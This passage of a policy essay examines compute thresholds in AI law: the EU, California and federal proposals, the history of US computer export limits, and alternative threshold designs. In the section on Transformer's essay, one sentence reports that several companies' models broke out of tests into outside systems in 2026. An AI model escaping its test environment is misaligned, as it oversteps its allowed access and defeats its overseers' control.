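None of the recommendations is law yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them. A lower threshold alone would not bring a similar incident within the law. The same is true of Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it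 posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in California's laws.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed that federal safety rules should cover large developers from 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that this threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, so the rules would burden smaller firms with much less capable systems (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily and would gain an advantage.

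Sacks's ratio is correct for the largest training runs: GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 10^27 FLOP, 100 times 10^25. But his argument assumes that the leading models also used the most training compute. McCandlish's statement days later challenges that assumption. If most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold, and a threshold near 10^27 would have missed all of those models.

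The claim about smaller firms is partly right. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a 10^25 run cost $7 million. If a dollar has bought 49% more computation each year since then, the same run now costs under $3 million. Final runs account for about 10% to 23% of research computing costs at the companies with known figures, so a developer might spend $11 million to $26 million on computing in total. A well-funded start-up can afford that. Inflection and Mistral both crossed 10^25 as young companies, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably crossed it too.

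However, Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, so a start-up above 10^25 FLOP would have duties only if it also met a size test. A revenue test like California's $500 million would exempt most start-ups. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a rule based on compute alone, like the EU's. Under the AI Act, even a small company has to meet the duties for models with systemic risk, unless it successfully contests the presumption.

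Anthropic's proposal would cover more of the leading companies' models than California's law does. But like any test based on a developer's size, it could exempt a developer that has little revenue but trains a very capable model.

### Judging each threshold by its purpose

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works fairly well as a first filter. A regulator who examines every model above it will see almost all of the leading ones, and can individually designate a leading model that falls below it, such as R1. This should remain true for some time. If methods improve threefold a year, it would take about four years before a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take two.

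The same threshold is too low to single out the most capable models. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model trained with more than ten times that much compute, 14 months after EU negotiators chose the number and almost six months before the duties began to apply. Older models such as GPT-4 and Inflection-2 are still above the threshold, though much better ones have replaced them. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use compute thresholds must either raise them over time or cope with a large number of models.

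California's threshold of 10^26 is more useful for identifying the largest training runs, and it keeps most small companies out. At the prices above, a single run of that size costs about $26 million, and the research behind it costs several times as much. But 10^26 is already too high as a test of ability, because it excludes most of Anthropic's models from 2026. New York and South Korea use the same number, so the same benefits and limitation apply there.

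The 10^26 threshold will also soon be too low for its other purpose. GPT-6 Astra used almost ten times that much computation, and the next record run will probably use more than ten times as much as models just above the threshold. Kumar and Manning expect between 27 and 81 models above it by the end of 2027. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but would exclude even more of the capable models trained with less computation.

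## How long did earlier legal limits on computer speed last?

The United States limited the speed of the computers its companies could freely export long before any government set a threshold for AI training. Between June 1991 and March 2002 it raised the limit seven times, almost a thousandfold in total, so each limit lasted about a year and a half on average. In 2006 it also had to replace the unit it used to measure speed.

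The controls dated from the Cold War and were meant to keep the Soviet Union and its allies from using Western computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. The early rules were informal, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control a list of about ten named machines, adding new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. In 1988 the US Commerce Department proposed a formal definition of a supercomputer at 160 million, the peak speed of the Cray-1. Three years later, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete.

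### How the government measured speed

In June 1991 the two countries replaced their list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, sets out how to calculate an MTOPS rating from a machine's hardware. The rating does not measure the machine's speed on any real program.

The calculation starts with the rate at which each processing unit adds or multiplies floating-point numbers, whichever is faster. It then adjusts for the length of the numbers in bits:

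rating of one unit = rate × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96).

A unit that works on 64-bit numbers keeps its full rate, and one that works on 32-bit numbers keeps two thirds of it. The last step adds the units together, with a discount for every unit after the fastest. If the units have separate memories and fast links, the 2nd to 32nd count at 75%, the 33rd to 64th at 60%, and later ones at less. A machine with 64 units, each performing 100 million 64-bit operations per second, therefore has a rating of

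100 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60) = 4,345 MTOPS,

compared with 6,400 by simple addition. Computers joined only by an ordinary local network did not count as one machine at all, so a buyer could link many small computers without reaching the limit.

### The limits from 1991 to 2006

The Clinton administration announced in September 1993 that it would raise the limit from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, as HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported. Japan would accept only 1,500, and that limit took effect the following February.

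In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four groups. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while states such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. South America and much of Asia could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a licence. For about 50 countries of greater concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel, the licence-free limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

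From 1996 on, the table follows the civilian limit for those 50 countries. The first two rows show the earlier definition of a supercomputer, which triggered special safeguards. They are not strictly comparable with the later rows, because some countries also needed licences for much slower machines. The yearly rise is the annual growth rate that would have raised each limit to the next one in the time it lasted.

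| Limit (MTOPS) | From | Lasted | Increase to the next limit | Implied yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | June 1991 | 2.7 years | 7.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 1,500 | February 1994 | 1.9 years | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 7,000 | January 1996 | 3.4 years | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 12,300 | July 1999 | 7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 20,000 | February 2000 (announced) | 7 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
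| 28,000 | August 2000 | 6 months | 3.0 times | 9.5 times |
| 85,000 | February 2001 | 1 year | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 190,000 | March 2002 | 4.1 years | New unit | Not comparable |

Most of the later dates come from McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a history written for Congress. Over the whole period the limit rose by

(190,000 ÷ 195)^(1/10.75) ≈ 1.9 times a year,

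or a doubling every 13 months. The rates for single rows partly reflect politics. The jump to 85,000, for example, came in the last days of the Clinton administration, which said it "would prefer to remove most controls on computer hardware exports", according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*.

The limit of 190,000 MTOPS lasted longest, and it started well above the ratings of ordinary machines. Most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Those at the top of that range would have needed a rating 16 times as high to reach the limit, although even those at the bottom were rated at 30 times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

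By then the unit was out of date. An MTOPS rating did not reflect how quickly a computer retrieved data from memory, and it was a poor measure of clusters of linked machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite three reports from 2000 and 2001 that called for abandoning MTOPS. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a measure based only on additions and multiplications of 64-bit or longer numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought this measure into US rules in April 2006. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 750 billion weighted operations per second. The two units weight operations differently, so the new limit is not directly comparable to the old one, although it is nominally four times as high.

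### The Power Mac G4

Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists the 400-megahertz version of the G4's Motorola chip at 2,469 MTOPS. That was more than twelve times the 1991 supercomputer limit and 2.6 times the rating of the Cray used to design the F-22 fighter. AMD's newest Athlon chip was rated at 2,130 MTOPS.

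Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, told customers that the government classed the Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to over 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes Apple's television advertisement, which showed tanks surrounding the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* still calls the episode a ban.

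The actual rules were milder. In the 50 countries of concern, sales to military buyers required a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. For a civilian buyer, Apple had to notify the Commerce Department and needed a licence only if a government agency objected within ten days. Countries under embargo could not buy slower computers either.

On 1 July, two months before the release, the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) predicted that single chips above 2,000 MTOPS would be on sale by early 2000. It declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. President Clinton immediately raised the civilian licence limit to 12,300 MTOPS. He also raised the military limit and the notification threshold to 6,500, but these changes took effect only in early 2000 because Congress had six months to review them. So for about five months,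 Apple had to give notice before selling a desktop to, say, a school in Israel, although the government had already concluded that it could not control such machines.

### A floor from the market and a ceiling from military needs

The 1996 limits drew on the study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Goodman and colleagues, who proposed choosing a limit between two bounds.

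The floor was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could not realistically keep from a foreign buyer. A computer might be hard to control because it was small, cheap, sold in large numbers through many dealers, or easy to upgrade without the maker's help. If a country of concern could build a faster computer itself, the speed of that computer became the floor instead. A limit below the floor would burden exporters without keeping any computers from foreign buyers.

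The ceiling depended on what military users needed. The researchers asked engineers and officers how slow a computer could be and still do a given job in useful time. The limit had to stay below the speed needed for the least demanding job that the floor had not yet reached, or it would release computers capable of that job.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one cluster of military uses starting at about 7,000, mainly in research and weapons design, and another at about 10,000, in operations such as battlefield surveillance. A limit of 7,000 was therefore defensible at the time, but they expected the floor to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The government nevertheless kept the civilian limit at 7,000 until July 1999.

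The ceiling could also fall. Goodman and colleagues observed that better algorithms and software reduce the computation a given task needs, so a job that once required a supercomputer can eventually run on an ordinary machine. The same effect lets developers match an older AI model with less training compute. With the floor rising and existing military tasks needing less computation, only new and more demanding tasks could keep the ceiling above the floor. Many of the military applications in the study already needed less than 1,000 MTOPS.

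By 1999 the government had abandoned the ceiling. The White House said its security agencies had found "no definitive line" between speeds useful to a military and speeds that were not. Officials then based limits only on the market. The 12,300 limit matched a computer with eight Intel processors that they expected to go on sale in mid-2000, and the 190,000 limit matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

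### The auditors' objections

GAO objected to this reasoning for years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford researchers had offered no empirical evidence that computers at the stated speeds were uncontrollable. Their criteria were also vague, placing the number of machines sold at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study covered only American military uses, and the government had not examined what other countries might do with faster computers. Officials also could not explain why they set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their main study put the floor at twice that.

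Commerce replied that computer technology was changing quickly and that fast computers alone would not improve a country's weapons industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this view, Commerce cited only the Stanford study.

In 1999 GAO examined the case of eight-processor computers. The Defense Department said manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor computers in the millions, but an industry forecast for 2000 was fewer than 200,000 sales of the eight-processor type. Buyers who wanted to add processors also had to go back to the manufacturer. GAO asked Commerce to define "widely available" and "controllability", and Commerce answered that the terms required judgement. After the limit rose to 190,000, GAO concluded that the increases "were not adequately justified", IT World Canada reported.

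These audits found that officials gave poor reasons for their numbers, but did not establish that the numbers were too high. GAO agreed that processors were getting faster and that the government did not generally control their export. Its figures also suggest that the 2,000 limit covered too many computers. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers above that speed for export to countries of concern. Only 141, or 3.4%, had needed a licence, and GAO treated the licence requirement as a sign that the buyer might have military connections.

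Loosening the controls also had drawbacks. The 1996 reform made sellers responsible for judging whether a buyer was civilian or military, and companies then illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million. Congress responded to such cases in 1997 by requiring sellers to notify the government in advance.

### How Congress's notice period delayed changes

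The same law required the president to justify to Congress any increase in the notification level and then wait six months. If limits had to rise 1.9-fold a year to keep up, a six-month wait left each new limit about 27% too low when it took effect. The White House complained that the delay limited its "ability to respond quickly to rapid changes in technology" and asked for one month instead.

In 2000 the government announced new limits almost as soon as the previous ones took effect. On 1 February, as the notification level of 6,500 came into force, the administration announced an increase to 12,500. That increase took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later the administration announced more. Congress shortened the notice period that October, apparently to 60 days, since the 2002 increase took effect 62 days after its announcement.

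A shorter notice period did not prevent other delays. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, but the president's report on it did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Inspectors also had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers in January 2002, some of them on machines that were no longer fast enough to need controls.

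### How far the comparison with AI thresholds holds

A fixed threshold for training compute has the same basic problem, but training compute grows faster. Export limits took almost eleven years to rise 974-fold. The largest training runs grow that much in 4.6 years at the average rate since AlexNet, or in 6.3 years at the slower rate since GPT-4. A legislature that revised its AI threshold as often as the US government revised its export limits would fall further behind between revisions.

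However, the export limits applied to speed, whereas a training threshold counts total operations, so a developer cannot avoid it by using slower machines for longer or by linking many small ones. If one theoretical operation is roughly equal to one FLOP, a Power Mac G4 running at its full rating could have repeated AlexNet's training run in about six years, and a machine at the 2002 limit could have done it in a month. The closest modern equivalent of an export limit is the threshold for computing clusters in Executive Order 14110, which was 10^20 operations per second, about 500 million times the 2002 limit.

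Export limits also followed the mass market, while the main AI laws are meant to follow the frontier. In January 2005 the fastest supercomputer performed 92 trillion operations per second, almost 500 times the export limit. The limit was that low because the government wanted to control every machine it still could, not just the fastest. It had to raise the limit once shops around the world sold computers above it, because requiring a licence could no longer keep those computers from anyone. An AI regulator isn't forced to raise its threshold when many developers cross it. It can still demand a safety report from a developer after a hundred others have crossed the threshold, though it may not have time to review every report.

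The pressure for revision also differs. Goodman and colleagues found that the government tended to put off reviews until industry complained loudly enough, and they recommended a review at least every twelve months. Computer makers had good reason to complain, because an outdated limit reduced their sales and added paperwork. AI companies have a similar reason to object when a threshold is too low, but when better training methods let capable models fall below it, the companies that benefit have no reason to ask for a lower one.

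## How can a threshold be kept up to date?

A threshold that started in 2012 at ten times AlexNet's training compute and rose fourfold every year would now be about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It would have stayed close to the largest runs for 14 years without any decision by a regulator. It would also miss most of the best models of 2026, because as the threshold rises with the largest runs, more capable models can be trained without reaching it. Legislators could instead require regular reviews, set the threshold in dollars, test what models can do or regulate whole companies.

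California's SB 53 contains useful criteria for comparing these designs. When the California Department of Technology advises on the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A fixed FLOP threshold does well on the first two criteria. To stay current, most of the alternatives give developers somewhat less certainty about whether the law will apply.

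### Revision by a regulator

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a rule adopted under powers granted in a law. The article lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change, although the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second a reason to raise it.

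The procedure is fast by legislative standards. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps tripling each year, as it has since GPT-4, it will grow by about a third in three months. The Commission has been slower than the procedure allows. The consolidated law of July 2026 still had the threshold that negotiators chose in December 2023, and the article sets no schedule for revising it.

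In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds, but the Department of Technology must send it recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The recommendations cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and must follow any federal definition that suits the purposes of the state's law. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, when the largest training run would be about three times as large as when the department wrote its advice.

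An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed faster updates, because it let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Opponents had some reason to worry, since a company planning a training run wants to know that the rules won't change before the run ends.

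In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, Singer and colleagues write that the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They describe a dilemma for governments, since acting early may entrench a bad policy but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence from the companies it covers. But a company that never crosses the threshold files nothing, so the law produces little evidence on whether the threshold is too high.

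Suppose a regulator had reviewed its threshold every two years after AlexNet, starting in September 2014. The largest training run would have grown 800-fold since the previous review in 2016, 20-fold in 2018 (using OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero), twofold in 2020, eightfold in 2022, and 20-fold in both 2024 and 2026. A regulator can respond to such uneven growth, but with reviews two years apart it would usually have been far behind. US export limits on computers had the same problem, even though the government changed them every year and a half on average.

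### Automatic indexing

An index puts the revision into the law itself. If a threshold starts at M times the largest run and rises h-fold a year while the largest runs grow g-fold, the runs catch up with it after

T = ln M ÷ ln(g ÷ h)

years. For a threshold that starts at ten times AlexNet's compute and rises fourfold a year, against runs that grow 4.5-fold, this gives

ln 10 ÷ ln(4.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 19.5 years,

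or early 2032. Without the index, the same threshold would last a year and a half.

The training compute of actual leading models would have crossed the indexed threshold much sooner. The table compares the two at each model's release.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Indexed threshold at that date (FLOP) | Compute as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, September 2014 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 6.8 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
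| Google's translation system, September 2016 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 5.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1.4 × 10^23 (OpenAI) or 6.5 × 10^20 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 × 10^21 | 27 or 0.1 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 |
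| Grok-3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Almost 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.8 |

The largest training runs grew elevenfold a year until 2016, so they exceeded the threshold early. They then grew 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the index, so the threshold gradually caught up and passed them in 2026. In between, the record-breaking runs and very few other runs exceeded it. A regulator who wanted to cover more runs could have started the threshold ten times lower, at AlexNet's own compute, and it would now be about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

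This good result depends on choosing a growth rate of four times a year. The trend known in 2012 suggested about 1.5 times a year, and OpenAI's 2018 analysis suggested more than eleven.

An index also keeps rising when growth in training compute slows. At the end of 2026, the threshold is 1.8 times the largest run. If growth then fell to twofold a year, that ratio would double every year, and by the end of 2030 the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^29 FLOP while the largest run was 1.6 × 10^28. The law would still be in force but would apply to no new model. Under Nesov's forecast, which assumes somewhat faster growth, the largest run of 2031 would be about an eighth of the threshold. A legislature could avoid this by suspending the increase in any year when no model crosses the threshold, but the threshold would then depend on developers' actual training runs, which somebody would have to measure.

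### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold is set as a fraction of the largest training run so far. The law could cover, for example, every model trained with more than a tenth as much computation as that run. Epoch AI uses the same cut-off to decide which models are close to the largest. Based on the largest runs since AlexNet, this threshold would have been 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP in September 2016, 3 × 10^22 after GPT-3, 2.1 × 10^24 after GPT-4 and about 10^26 now. California's fixed threshold therefore happens to be about where this one would be at the end of 2026.

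The regulator's workload would stay fairly steady. The formula that reproduces Kumar and Manning's forecast gives

(1 ÷ 0.16) × ln 10 ≈ 14 new models a year,

however large the runs become. Their own forecast for a threshold of this kind is 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. A fixed threshold covers more new models every year.

Developers would find this rule harder to plan for, since the threshold would depend on training runs their competitors keep secret. The threshold would have risen from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when xAI released Grok-3, so another company's training run would have removed GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B from the law's coverage. A law could prevent this by applying to each model the threshold in force when its training began.

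The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. Using OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the threshold in late 2017 would have been 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero was low enough that Google's translation system held the record instead, and the threshold would have been a twentieth as high. Confidential reports from the largest developers would solve most of this problem. The regulator could then publish one threshold each year for all training runs starting the following year, so developers would know in advance whether they were covered.

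### A threshold in dollars

A law can also cover models that cost more than a fixed sum to train, such as the $100 million in the vetoed SB 1047. As chips improve, the same sum buys more computation, so the equivalent FLOP threshold rises without any revision to the law. If computation per dollar kept growing at the recent rate of 49% a year, that threshold would rise about 54-fold in a decade.

A threshold of $100 million set in 2012 would have applied to no one for more than ten years. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which would make it one of the first models above the threshold. GPT-6 Astra, at roughly $1 billion, is about the first to cost ten times the threshold. The dollar threshold therefore stayed within a factor of ten of the frontier for around three and a half years after GPT-4, while a compute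 threshold set at GPT-4's level would have stayed within that range for less than two years, until Grok-3 used more than ten times as much compute.

Cost is harder to establish than computation. Erdil and Besiroglu put the purchase price of GPT-4's chips at about $400 million, but OpenAI could reuse those chips for other models, so it is unclear how much of that price to count toward GPT-4. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem by pricing computation at market rental rates, but the result would still have depended on the rate. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, while at Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 it buys 10^26.

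Some proposals use much smaller sums. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys 7 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so it would have included small student models that other laws miss.

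### Why a rising threshold misses more capable models

Any threshold that rises in FLOP adds to the effect of better methods. If the threshold rises h-fold a year and methods improve a-fold, a model just below it after t years has the ability that would have required

(h × a)^t

times the original threshold with the original methods. With a threefold yearly improvement in methods, the designs compare as follows.

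| Threshold | Yearly rise in FLOP | Equivalent multiple of the original threshold after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of FLOP | None | 59,000 |
| Fixed number of dollars | 1.49 times | 3.2 million |
| One tenth of the largest run, at the growth rate since GPT-4 | 3 times | 3.5 billion |
| Index of four times a year | 4 times | 62 billion |

These figures assume that present rates continue for much longer than anyone can forecast, but the difference appears within a few years. If the EU had raised its threshold of 10^25 FLOP fourfold each year from December 2023, it would now be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Among models with published estimates or informed guesses of their training compute, only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos and Mythos 5 would be above it. Developers could train a model just below this new threshold that would have needed 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 methods, which is 1,700 times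 the original threshold.

An index would therefore have spared the Commission from dealing with dozens of outdated models, but it would also have excluded most of the Claude models of 2026. That tradeoff could be acceptable if the law is meant to govern how giant training projects are managed, but not if it is meant to address what models can do to hospitals or power grids.

### Compute joined to revenue

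SB 53 and the Illinois law apply their heaviest duties only to companies that also pass a revenue test, which partly addresses the problem of cheaper chips bringing too many companies over the compute threshold.

The revenue test does not extend the law to capable models below the compute threshold, because a company has to meet both tests. It can also exempt the company with the most capable model. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was well below $100 million, according to press reports, so under SB 53's rule it would not have been a large developer when it released GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. Google would have been one throughout, because it had billions in revenue long before AlexNet.

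Revenue measures how well a company sells its products, but investors can pay for a record-breaking training run before the company has anything to sell. A spending test would have covered OpenAI earlier than a revenue test. Alternatively, a law could cover any company with either high revenue or high spending, which would leave fewer gaps than a revenue test alone.

### Tests of ability

A capability trigger applies the law to any model that reaches a given score on a test. The score does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so better methods, distillation and long answers cannot take a capable model below the threshold.

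A legal trigger set in 2012 at AlexNet's accuracy on photographs would have covered EfficientNet-b0 seven years later, even though that network needed only 1/44 of AlexNet's compute to reach that accuracy. A compute threshold near AlexNet's level would have missed it. But by then the accuracy trigger would also have covered almost every image classifier in use, including students' coursework. It would not have covered AlphaGo or GPT-3, which did not classify photographs. The ImageNet contest ended in 2017, when the best entries made errors on fewer than 3% of the photographs.

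A regulator would have to keep choosing new tests, much as it would have to keep updating a FLOP threshold. A combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this work, because its managers can add harder benchmarks while keeping old and new models on one scale. A law could cover every model within a set distance of the highest score. Such a law would cover Claude Fable 5.2, whatever its training compute, because the model set a record of 174 on that index in November 2026.

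A developer can't test a model's abilities before it has the model, and by then the risks of training and internal use may already have arisen. For this reason, Heim and Koessler reject such tests as a first filter, though they accept that the tests track risk better than compute does. They suggest combining the two, using compute for early notice and tests to catch capable models that the compute threshold misses. They also suggest adding the number of users, which a developer learns only after release, to find models that many people depend on.

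The AI Act already comes close to this combination. The Commission can designate a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP without changing the threshold, but only if it notices the model and has the staff to justify the designation.

### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the law to developers based on a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. The company's duties would then cover its conduct generally, including its work on models it never releases.

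This removes most of the difficulty in deciding what to count. Research spending includes the experiments that a FLOP count leaves out. OpenAI's duties would have stayed the same when it moved from GPT-4.5 to the smaller GPT-5, and Anthropic would be covered regardless of which Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

In 2012, a rule based on spending would have led a regulator to Google and missed AlexNet, which three university researchers developed using two gaming cards. Today's leading models cost far more than AlexNet did, but a small company can still modify an open model or find a cheaper method, and a spending rule would not cover that company until it had grown.

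Spending thresholds also become outdated. Computing budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic are rising three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that now spends a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about two years. A compute threshold set at ten times the largest training run would last about as long at the growth rate since GPT-4. A spending threshold would at least apply to companies, and there are fewer companies than models.

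### Should the law use compute at all?

Sara Hooker objects that compute is only weakly linked to risk, so updating a threshold would not make it a good one. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper built on her work, compares compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and for the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles. According to the paper, the quantity measured in those fields has a direct and well-documented relation to harm. For AI, the links from compute to ability and from ability to risk are both uncertain. Better data and later training can raise ability with little extra compute, and how people use a model affects how much harm it does.

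Cohere, an AI company where Hooker then led a research group, gives examples of small models that beat large ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Comparing parameters exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because Meta trained the smaller model on more data, about 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon. Llama still used only a fifth as much compute, and it came out seven months later.

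Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds do, since the US order and the AI Act mostly use them as a first filter. They would allow some precautions from the start if developers could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. They also argue that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

Part of their case has weakened since 2024. They recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later stages usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew. Later training took about 20% as much as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and reportedly accounted for 85% of total compute for Cursor's Composer 2.5. A threshold that counted only pre-training would now miss much of what makes such models capable.

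Ball raised a different objection in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. US banking law applies stricter rules to larger banks, but banks generally still want to grow. Every AI developer already wants to reduce compute costs, and a legal threshold adds another reason to use less compute. This extra incentive is probably small for most developers. Halving a run of 10^26 FLOP already saves about $13 million at current prices, so the law should affect decisions mainly when a planned run is close to the threshold.

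Ball then argues that a government has no good option. If it raises the threshold as the frontier advances, it regulates only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities unobserved. If it keeps the threshold at about 10^26 FLOP, the law will eventually cover much of the industry. The first objection has held up better. Claude models below 10^26 FLOP have reached the frontier, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 has built working attacks on a web browser. But only seven models have estimates or informed guesses above 10^26 FLOP, and they come from three companies. Even Kumar and Manning's forecast, which looks too high so far, gives only 81 such models by the end of 2028.

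Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that without a compute threshold as a first filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. It proposes a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, which the government would raise for the next generation of models if tests found nothing dangerous in those above it.

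This would be a sensible rule for revision, because the direction would depend on evidence about danger. It would not support an increase now, because an increase requires that the tests find nothing dangerous, and in 2026 several companies' models broke out of tests and into outside systems. The essay deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run. For models like o1, whose abilities come partly from later stages, it suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did.

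The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Ball would keep reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute and otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and guidance on testing. Heim and Koessler would not use compute alone to decide what a developer must do. They mainly disagree about whether a filter that misses some dangerous models is better than none. Without a filter, a regulator would at first have to test every model or rely on developers' goodwill, so the case for keeping one seems stronger, provided that the regulator can add models that fall below the threshold.

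### The federal proposals of 2026

Three proposals before the US Congress would regulate frontier AI nationally. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on 23 July 2026. It uses California's threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). That is ten times the threshold in Anthropic's proposal.

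The heavier duties depend on the size of the company. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, reports that a developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it took in over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The lower pair would cover a well-funded young company much sooner than SB 53's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. The higher pair may not apply only to the largest companies for long, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though some of that was for serving customers.

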